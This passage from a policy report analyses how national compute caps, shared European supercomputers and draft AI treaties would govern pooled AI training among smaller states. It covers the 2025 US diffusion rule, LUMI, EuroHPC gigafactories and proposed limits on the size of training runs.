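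The cap for each country in the middle class was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in total from 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the cap was equal to 50,000 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same number but refers to "advanced GPUs" instead of H100s.

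The cap applied to a country's stock of chips, not to training compute. Chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting towards the cap, and chips delivered before 2025 were excluded. A government could as much as double its cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said these agreements also covered export controls and clean energy. When the rule came out, no countries were listed as having given such assurances.

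Much of the trade fell outside the caps. Any organisation in the middle class could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without using up its country's allocation, so thirty unrelated organisations buying the maximum would have received 51,000 in a year, more than the national cap for three years. Companies that the Bureau had certified as secure had separate allowances, some of them much larger than a country's. A treaty to limit a state's total compute would have to count all of these chips.

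### The split in the European Union

The ten uncapped members of the Union were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen others, including Austria, Luxembourg, Poland and Portugal. The Bureau's tests for the top class were whether a government had measures to stop chips being diverted and whether its firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The Bureau did not explain why Spain met these tests but Portugal did not.

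The European Commission objected the same day, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden*. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that letting the Union buy chips without limits was in America's own economic and security interest. It called the Union an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule sorted member states into tiers and so threatened the single market.

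The complaint about the single market had substance, because some goods and services that normally move freely between member states would have needed American permission. A German company that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to pass them to a company located or headquartered in Poland without that permission, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The body that runs the Union's shared supercomputers has its seat in Luxembourg, a capped country, so it could not have used the licence-free route for a machine in Finland.

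The European Union won the right at Kyoto to count its members' emissions together. The seventeen members capped by the 2025 American rule had allocations totalling the equivalent of 850,000 H100s, but the rule gave the Union no legal status that would have let it combine them.

### No pooling by countries, some sharing through companies

AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contains no clause that let capped countries combine their allocations. Exporters had to apply for a separate licence for each country and calculate each country's total separately. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sold under an ordinary licence counted against the allocation of the country that hosted them.

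If Poland, Czechia and Hungary had wanted to build one centre with 150,000 H100s in Poland, the Polish cap would have limited them to 50,000. Shipping Czech chips to Poland would have needed another American licence, and the chips would then have counted against Poland's cap, so a country could not use a neighbour's unused allocation. The rule was stricter than the CFE Treaty, which let a country give up part of its tank allowance so that an ally could raise its own.

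The rule did not deal with countries that kept their chips at home and linked the three sites by network for one training run. The distance would have made training somewhat less efficient, and the rule's separate control on model weights would still have applied. That control required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more, even if a foreign company had trained it abroad on chips that the rule covered. The Bureau would normally have refused a licence for recipients outside the top class. Poland could have let its partners use a joint model over the internet but could not have sent them copies.

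Publishing the weights would have avoided the problem, because the control exempted published models. The three governments would have had to choose between keeping the weights in one country and releasing them to the whole world. Drafters of a compute treaty should expect the same difficulty. Permission to pool compute is worth much less to the smaller members if they have no right to the resulting model.

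The rule gave companies more flexibility than governments. A company that met the Bureau's security standards could become a "national validated end user", with an allowance for each country in which the Bureau had authorised it to operate. This allowance rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027 and did not count against the national cap. The White House expected these companies to serve "local, governmental, and regional customers", so one of them could have supplied several capped countries from a single site. Joint owners could apply together, and the rule did not require them to be from the same country.

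The conditions required the host government to have an agreement with Washington. The company had to list its customers and show that it could prove the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. It could run AI models for customers anywhere the rules allowed, but without American permission it could not train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the top-class countries, or rent its chips to a customer from a capped country to do so.

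In effect, the Bureau allowed a large shared facility but put a ceiling on each model trained there. With 320,000 H100s, a company would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than four days, so the size of the facility would not have restrained it. Any restraint depended on the rule about use and on the Bureau's right to see the company's records and inspect the site. A treaty that lets several small states share a data centre would need a similar rule and similar rights of inspection.

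The Bureau also anticipated that developers might train a model in stages to stay under the threshold, so its count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning, with an allowance for modest additions to published models. But each stronger open model would have raised the threshold, because a model fell outside the control if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best published model. That made sense for an export control, since a buyer who can download an equally good model has no reason to steal one. A treaty's limit on training runs would have to tighten instead.

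Certified companies from the top-class countries could instead place up to 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside those countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. A firm with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Portugal, more than Portugal's own allocation, but the Portuguese government would have had no claim on those chips.

### What the allocations could train

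The table shows how much training compute different holdings would give in 100 days, using the earlier, somewhat generous estimate of 10^15 useful FLOP per second for each H100.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capped country | 50,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 231 |
| One country with an American agreement | 100,000 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 116 |
| Three capped countries together | 150,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 77 |
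| One certified company in 2027 | 320,000 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 36 |
| The seventeen capped EU members together | 850,000 | 7.3 × 10^27 | 14 |

Three countries that pooled their chips could have passed 10^27 FLOP in a training run within 100 days, while one country on its own would have fallen well short. But one country could have reached it in eight months. A cap on chips limits how fast a state can train, so it limits the size of a run only if there is also a time limit.

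A single capped country could also have reached 10^26 FLOP in 23 days, even though the Bureau wrote that models trained with that much compute would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten American security. The Bureau defended the caps by saying they let countries develop any model "short of the frontier", meaning any model less advanced than the best at the time. It set certified companies' allowances to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The national caps were thus low relative to what it expected American companies to have by 2027, not relative to a fixed level of danger. Many separate buyers would have shared a country's 50,000 chips, so a single training run on all of them was unlikely unless the government organised it.

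### A limit that other countries had not agreed to

The rule was a unilateral US export control. The capped countries had not negotiated their allocations, signed anything or received a promise in return. The lack of a pooling clause therefore shows what Washington wanted, but is weak evidence of what states would accept in treaty negotiations. Smaller states could make the right to pool a condition of joining, as the European Union did at Kyoto.

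The United States also put no limit on its own training. The White House said one purpose of the rule was "keeping frontier training at home". If three capped countries had pooled their chips for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, they would have reduced the American lead without breaking any limit that applied to every country. Under a treaty with a common run limit, the objection to the same run would be stronger, because the United States would have accepted the limit too.

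The rule was also enforced differently from a treaty quota. Its duties fell on exporters and buyers. If a country reached its cap, American officials would have refused further licences, so no provision on fallback liability was necessary. This was possible because the United States had legal control over most of the world's advanced chips, including those that other countries made with its technology. A country could still have bought chips outside American control, and these would not have counted towards its cap. A treaty quota would have to cover every chip in a state's territory and make the state responsible for them.

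### Withdrawal and country-by-country deals

In May 2025 the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The last reason was close to the European complaint.

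The American government then negotiated with individual countries. The same month it announced plans with the United Arab Emirates for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, from which American cloud companies would serve customers up to 3,200 kilometres away. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the finished campus could hold about 5 million H100s. In November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each approval exceeded the Biden rule's cap for a whole country.

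These deals gave the host countries far more than a uniform cap would have, but depended on each government's relations with Washington. A small state with little money or energy to offer has less to bargain with. Uniform allocations at least gave Malta the same allowance as India, though Malta could hardly have used it.

### The Carnegie proposal for a coalition on compute

In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed that democracies cooperate instead. Phillips-Robins had advised the commerce secretary whose department wrote the 2025 rule. The paper calls for a coalition that "pools its geography, power generation, capital markets, and supply chain strengths". Members would approve one another's investments faster, adopt a common industrial policy for inputs such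 as critical minerals, research AI safety together and share standards for reporting incidents.

The pooling here is economic. The paper does not recommend national allowances that members could combine, or a ceiling on the size of a training run. Its recommendations are meant to keep the centre of AI development in democratic countries, which the paper says requires a shift in relative progress rather than a faster overall build-up.

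Its evidence still bears on compute quotas, because it shows that an allowance may be of little use to a state without the means to use it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. All three were in the uncapped class in 2025, so American export limits do not explain the gap. The paper's financial model points to slow permits and grid connections. It estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The paper acknowledges that its figures rest on public data and many assumptions, but the estimated loss from delay is large enough that delay probably does cost more than doubled electricity prices.

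This gives states with small quotas a reason to share a site in whichever member can connect it to the grid fastest, and to avoid long negotiations over where to put it. If a coalition formed to outcompete its rivals, a state outside it would have good reason to ask for a run limit before letting the members combine their quotas.

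## Shared AI computing facilities in Europe and among middle powers

European countries already share supercomputers, although no treaty limits how much compute they may use. The largest machines cost more than most of these countries could justify spending alone, so their governments pool money rather than quotas. Some researchers now want middle powers to go further and develop advanced AI models together.

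### How EuroHPC and LUMI divide a machine

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. Its members are the European Union and participating countries, including some outside the Union, such as Norway. It operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which replaced a 2018 regulation. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union extended EuroHPC's mandate to very large AI data centres.

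LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, has the clearest sharing rules. Half of its computing time belongs to EuroHPC and half to the countries in the LUMI consortium, and each country's share depends on how much it paid (LUMI's *Resource allocation*). Lappalainen's *LUMI for Business* lists ten members: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The Netherlands joined later. Each country distributes its time under its own rules, treating LUMI as an extension of its national computers.

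EuroHPC awards the other half to proposals selected by peer review and reserves up to 20 per cent of that half for companies. Researchers anywhere in the Union can apply, whether or not their governments helped pay for LUMI, according to LUMI's *Get started*. A Bulgarian laboratory, for example, can win time this way even though Bulgaria has no national share.

LUMI-AI, a newer machine for AI work, will start running in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC is paying half of its budget of just over €612 million, and six countries (Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland) are together paying the other half. Norway is paying €20.4 million and will receive just over 3 per cent of the computing time, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer*, so its share of the time matches its share of the cost. Hildegunn Vada, who heads Sigma2, Norway's national supercomputing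 body, argues that Norway needs computing power that is in Europe and follows European rules.

A 3.3 per cent share of a machine's time over a year equals 12 days' use of the whole machine. On a computer with 24,000 H100-equivalents, that is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Norway could get the same total from 800 H100-equivalents of its own running all year, but sharing would let it finish sooner if the operators allowed it to use the whole machine at once.

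LUMI's members pool hardware but keep their shares separate. A compute treaty could accommodate this without a rule on joint fulfilment, by counting each country's use of the shared machine against its own quota. The half that belongs to EuroHPC would be harder to account for, because the treaty would have to specify whether a Portuguese team's run in Finland counts against Portugal, Finland or a joint account.

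*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats EuroHPC as a case of pooled public compute. It applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. One of her principles is that rules on taking from a shared resource should match rules on contributing to it, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a pool is unstable if members can take without giving. LUMI's national shares follow this principle closely. Union governments also contribute to the budget that pays for the merit-based half.

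Sharing by contribution gives poor countries the smallest shares. Quotas could change this, because a state with no money for chips could contribute unused quota that its partners need and ask for time on the machine in return.

### AI factories and gigafactories in late 2026

EuroHPC oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and smaller firms. It chose 13 at first and added six in October 2025, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU (2025)). The most powerful machine in the network is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

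On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids to build up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets minimum sizes for four medium and three large projects, each in two phases. The table shows how long each would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP, using the earlier estimate of 10^15 useful FLOP per second for each H100. These times assume that every chip works on the run, which an operator with other customers would not allow for long.

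| Facility | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 482 | Running |
| Medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 463 | Bids due 4 February 2027 |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 289 | Bids due 30 December 2026 |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 154 | Depends on the next Union budget |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 116 | Depends on the next Union budget |
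| All seven at full size, linked | 600,000 | 19 | No such plan |

EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they must open their sites within 18 months of signing their contracts. The first sites will therefore probably open in 2028. They can expand to full size only when money from the budget that begins that year becomes available, and the operators then have up to 12 months to install the extra chips.

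Private companies will pay most of the cost, which EuroHPC JU puts at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. The Union and the participating states will buy computing time at an agreed price for five years. The Union's payments may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, or €500 million for a medium project and €1 billion for a large one over both phases. States must at least match the Union's payments, and several may do so together. In the tender's example, one state pays €120 million and another €80 million.

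If the Union and the states each paid 17 per cent of the equipment cost and received 17 per cent of the time, together they would control the equivalent of a full-size large gigafactory for 124 days a year, slightly more than the 116 days needed for 10^27 FLOP. But EuroHPC plans to take 40 per cent of its time at large sites as ready-made services, such as access to existing models. The remaining 74 days would yield about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The real figure would probably be lower, because the price also has to cover electricity, staff and profit.

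The public buyers will normally share the machine with commercial customers. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large general-purpose model, the operator must try to provide one undivided block of computing power. This clause matters most for a limit on the size of training runs, because it could allow many small purchases of time to be combined into one large run.

Most of the compute would still belong to private customers, possibly including American cloud companies. If a treaty counted all training against the host country's quota, foreign firms' runs would use up part of Spain's or Finland's allowance. If it counted training against the customer's country instead, inspectors would need the operator's customer records. EuroHPC JU already requires operators to screen every user, and a public body must approve access for foreign customers that raise security concerns. A treaty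 inspectorate could build on those rules.

A gigafactory may also have sites in several countries, one per country, and at least one of them must have 75,000 H100-equivalents at full size. If one site is full-scale and another is smaller, the Union divides its money between them in proportion to their number of chips. For example, if one site had 40,000 chips and the other 10,000, the first would receive €160 million of a €200 million payment and the second €40 million.

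Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three smaller firms are preparing a cross-border gigafactory bid for Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists Estonia and Latvia among the eighteen EU member states that have signed up to buy compute jointly with EuroHPC. Through a cross-border bid, a small country can host a site without paying for a full gigafactory.

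### The case for a partnership of bridge powers

EuroHPC gives countries computing time but doesn't train a common model for them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would. Its 29 signatories, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want "AI bridge powers" to build models close to the best in the world. They define bridge powers as countries with significant research talent, data and computing power but too little scale to sustain such work alone. They don't list the countries, and most of the facilities they mention are European, but the definition would also fit countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

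Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without its own leading AI models faces risks whether or not it adopts American or Chinese systems. If it adopts them, the supplier could copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Freely downloadable models reduce dependence on suppliers, but their licences can forbid military uses, and governments may stop their release once the models become dangerous enough. Abecassis and colleagues think that companies backed by a single middle-sized state would duplicate one another's spending and remain behind.

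Pooling helps most with training because the cost of training does not depend on how many people use the finished model. Ten countries that share one training run can split its cost, and each then pays only to serve its own users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. The OECD published this shorter version of the argument with a note that the views are not its own.

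Abecassis and colleagues' chart of AI computing clusters in October 2025 shows the United States with 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China with 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 with 79,000 together. If those six had devoted every chip to one run, they would have needed 147 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. The total of about 1.4 million is far below Epoch AI's later count of 20.2 million chips worldwide, so the chart probably covers only part of the world's hardware, and its proportions are more useful than its totals.

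The projected costs in the table are based on 2025 estimates and the assumption that past growth continues, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 a year for clusters.

| Cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

They warn that the underlying data are unreliable, and they cite much higher forecasts. Amodei, for instance, had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

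Germany or Japan could afford a single $6.6 billion run, so these figures alone do not show that a middle-sized country cannot build a frontier model. Keeping up, however, takes several runs a year, many experiments and a new cluster every few years. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no bridge power could sustain this on domestic hardware without something like a wartime economy, but they give no annual budget for it. Their argument is convincing for smaller countries and less certain for the largest.

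If training runs were capped at 10^27 FLOP, the cost of the largest run would stop growing 2.4 times a year and would fall as chips improved. A rich middle power might then be able to train at the cap without partners, if its quota was large enough. Countries with small quotas would still need partners, however cheap the run became.

Abecassis and colleagues also claim that bridge powers could attract enough talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, they count 87 who either work outside the United States and China or came from elsewhere. The second group includes people who have made their careers in America, so the figure is a count of potential recruits and probably overstates how many would move.

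The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on what they put in. The founders would decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them.

They say the opportunity is closing, because a coordinated group can still afford the cost of training but later entrants will face larger rivals and a loss of researchers. They expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gave 2027 as the date for Alice Recoque. The gigafactories will open later than expected and, unless bidders exceed the minimum, with at most half as many chips. The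 delays support their warning about time but give less reason to share their confidence that the pooled hardware will be enough.

### Training across separately owned centres

A partnership can spread its chips across several sites. The OECD article cites a project on distributed and federated learning by GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol in England. In federated learning, each centre trains a copy of the same model on its own data. It then sends the changes in the model's weights to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Each centre's data stay in its own country, and the centre keeps control of its machines.

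Abecassis and colleagues cite the project as proof that countries can already pool compute this way. The OECD article describes it more cautiously, as a collaboration that "will focus on" these techniques. Neither source gives the size of any model trained across the two countries. The method works in principle, but Abecassis and colleagues accept that chips concentrated in one place will still perform somewhat better.

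Federated training is harder for a compute treaty to handle than a shared building. As when states take turns training one model, no single country's account shows the size of the whole run. The traffic between the sites might be the inspectors' best evidence. But there are also ordinary commercial reasons to connect sites across borders, as in the Nordic and Baltic bid.

### Cost, delay and another competitor

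Funding for the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories is uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion was firm, which matches the Union's first-phase payments. The Union and the states plan to provide up to €10 billion in all and hope private investors will add at least €20 billion. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026), an opinion piece, describes the public money as guaranteed demand for private operators. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

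Even a full gigafactory, at €4–5 billion, would cost only about a quarter as much as the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. All seven together would cost more than one such cluster, but EuroHPC expects to spread them over at least seven countries. Most of the chips would also be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so a partnership meant to reduce dependence on the United States would still depend on American hardware and export policy.

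Joint decisions have been slow. EuroHPC chose Finland to host LUMI-AI in December 2024, opened the tender in May 2025 and announced the signed contract at the end of August 2026 (EuroHPC JU (2026)). If the machine starts on schedule, the process will have taken two and a half to three years. At the growth rate in the Blueprint, the cost of a leading cluster would rise five- to sevenfold over that time.

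The gigafactory timetable has slipped as well. EuroHPC had planned to open bidding in February 2026 or later, and opened it at the end of July with a deadline of 12 November. It later gave bidders for medium sites until February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, the second time to help companies prepare their bids (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). Joint government decisions therefore explain only part of the delay.

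The rules on national funding also encourage governments to compete for sites. According to EuroHPC JU's FAQ, a state's financial commitment lapses if no gigafactory is selected on its territory, though the state may choose to support a site elsewhere. This protects taxpayers, but it gives each government a reason to back a site at home even when a single large facility would train models faster. A compute coalition that wanted one shared centre would have to persuade members to pay for chips in another country, as LUMI's members have done on a much smaller scale.

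Abecassis and colleagues recommend that member states oversee the partnership while its appointed leaders make day-to-day decisions, and they warn against the long consensus procedures of some earlier projects. Their main examples of successful cooperation are the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but neither had to keep up with a field in which the cost of competing roughly doubles every year.

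A coalition could also make the race to build powerful AI worse. The Blueprint's stated aim is to "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier", and it proposes no limit on the partnership's training. If the partnership succeeded, American and Chinese developers would have another rival, and there would be one more powerful model that spies could steal or users could misuse.

Abecassis and colleagues answer that their partnership would compete on reliability and responsible development, which could draw researchers away from less careful companies. They also expect it to give bridge powers more influence over international rules, and they think its members would be less likely to keep the benefits of AI to themselves because their interests would differ. The first claim is plausible if customers and researchers want reliability. But whenever the partnership fell behind, it would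 face the same pressure to cut corners as its rivals, and governments that had spent tens of billions would not want to stop.

The objection becomes more serious the more the partnership succeeds. With the hardware available in 2025, bridge powers would hardly have affected the leaders' plans. A partnership at the frontier would affect them, so its supporters cannot promise both parity and no effect on the race. A run limit that applied to everyone would remove much of this conflict, since the coalition could catch up with the leaders without anyone going further. Some draft AI treaties contain such limits.

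### A network led by China

Bridge powers would form a group without either of the two leaders in AI. In September 2026, Xi Jinping instead offered developing countries an open-source AI network led by China. Hsiao reported that he made the offer at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, on the same weekend that Trump rejected a slowdown.

Countries that cannot afford to train their own models can download an open-source one, adapt it to their languages and keep using it even if relations with China deteriorate. The offer is cheaper than anything in the Blueprint and doesn't require members to build a data centre first. But these countries would depend on Chinese developers for each new version, and Beijing could stop publishing the strongest models. Abecassis and colleagues see this risk in all open releases.

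If a compute treaty existed, such a network might also become a bubble. Suppose China had a quota of 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, ten developing countries in the network had 10^26 each, and the limit on a single training run was 10^27. China could already do five runs at the limit each year, and adding its partners' quotas would allow a sixth but not a larger run. If the ten formed a group without China, together they could do one run at the limit each year, which none of them could do alone.

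The ten might still prefer to give their quotas to China in return for models, because China has the chips and engineers to use them. China would then use allowances that would otherwise go unused, as in the proposed American bubble with Russia, and the ten would have little say in what it trained. A concentration limit like the CFE Treaty's would prevent this if it counted compute by who controls the training rather than who receives the model.

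## What draft AI treaties would let a coalition train

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of compute. The drafts limit each training run or each model, whoever produces it, so a coalition would face the same limit as a single state. Its members could share the cost of a run, but they would have no quotas to combine.

### Limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

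Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning training above 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose the same figure. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other drafts with higher limits: one by Al Ramiah and others, one by Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, a later plan that Miotti co-wrote. The last column of the table shows how many H100-equivalents, each performing 10^15 useful FLOP per second, would reach each limit in a year of continuous training.

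| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed (FLOP per second) | H100-equivalents that reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | None | 32 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | No ban, but monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 32 |
| Al Ramiah and others, 2025 | 10^25 | None listed | None listed | 320 |
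| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19, licence above 10^17 | 32,000 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20, licence above 10^18 | 32,000 |

Pooling would not allow larger training runs under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because almost any government could reach that limit alone. Thirty-two H100s would be enough, and they cost about $1 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Norway's share of the planned LUMI-AI supercomputer would be enough for 25 such runs a year. Pooling would matter a great deal under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which even the German supercomputer JUPITER could not reach within a year.

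The low limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce, however. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 12 days to reach 10^24. Satellites may miss sites below about 10,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A treaty with the low limit would make joint fulfilment unnecessary, but its inspectors would have to find very small sites.

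Better algorithms would loosen a compute limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would slow this by restricting research into better algorithms, and Miotti would have governments review the limit at least once a year.

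The two drafts with a 10^27 limit also ban computing speeds above a set level. A speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, the limit in *A Narrow Path*, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and 10^20 to about 100,000. If the limit covers all the chips working on one model, two states with 8,000 chips each could not link them under *A Narrow Path*, although each could use its own. A run at 10^19 FLOP per second would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would be stricter than the ban on large runs. It would be a direct obstacle to a coalition that wanted to combine its chips, and inspectors could check compliance before any training began.

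### Permission from Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to control it. In their draft agreement, the United States and China would take the lead and be the first members of the executive council, which could act only if both countries agreed.

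A member state, or a company within its borders, could carry out any run below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would first have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. A joint project by Canada, Japan and South Korea would therefore need American and Chinese consent for any run above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit.

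The agreement's technical body could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes that its director considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed them. A coalition could apply for this exception, but on the same terms as a single state.

Neither this draft nor Miotti's treaty contains national quotas or a clause on joint fulfilment. Miotti's treaty confirms that groups of states may add their own regulations, but this would not allow them larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list no national allowances or group totals for the other drafts, but their comparison covers enforcement and might not record such clauses.

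Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the executive council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which is the closest the draft comes to an aggregate cap. The draft does not divide these chips among countries. Sales between members would normally go ahead, so the chips would go to whoever could pay. If the council set the limit low, poorer members would probably demand guaranteed shares, which would in effect be quotas.

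The draft treaty encourages shared sites. Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, which is partly why Scher and colleagues chose that limit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. States would have to merge facilities if the technical body found there were too many to monitor. They could move chips abroad with 14 days' notice and the body's approval, so several small states could apparently put theirs in one country.

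In an appendix on how governments might build up to the agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without running separate programmes. They do not explain how these would work.

A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand its larger chip clusters over to the council's control or make them permanently unusable. Japan faced no such requirement when it withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty. If the country hosting a shared centre left, its partners could lose their chips without having broken any rule, so they would need a separate agreement on compensation or relocation.

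### A consortium exempt from the limit

Under Miotti's treaty, governments would negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban on training above the compute limit and to study very powerful AI systems. The agency could lift the ban only if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build AI that matched or surpassed people. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that cites the treaty, calls the enforcing body the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Under the paper's proposal, the consortium would be exempt from the compute limit and could train models that no state or company was allowed to train. The treaty text does not include this exemption.

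For a small state, joining the world's only large AI project would be the fullest possible form of pooling. The state would share in the project, and there would be no rival project to race against. Governments would have one site to guard, and researchers who need powerful models to learn how to control them could work there.

The main objection is that the danger of a training run does not depend on who carries it out. If nobody knows how to control a system trained above the limit, an international staff could not control it either. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument in rejecting plans that rely on regulators or an international body to build such systems safely. They might accept a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

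The objection also makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. If governments set it at a level that is safe to exceed, they will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If they set it where safety is unknown, the consortium should not exceed it either. An absolute ban is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts a trusted group.

This argument is strong for the risk that an AI system will escape control, but weaker for theft, misuse and racing, which depend on who holds a model and how well they protect it. The dilemma also leaves out the safety margin in a cautious limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect danger only at some higher level. Within that margin, one closely watched project might be less risky than many competing ones.

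A coalition of only some states has a weaker claim to an exemption than a worldwide consortium. Rivals outside it would have reason to demand the same treatment, so it could not promise to end a race. It would also be no better at controlling a dangerous system.

### Permits that a developer could buy

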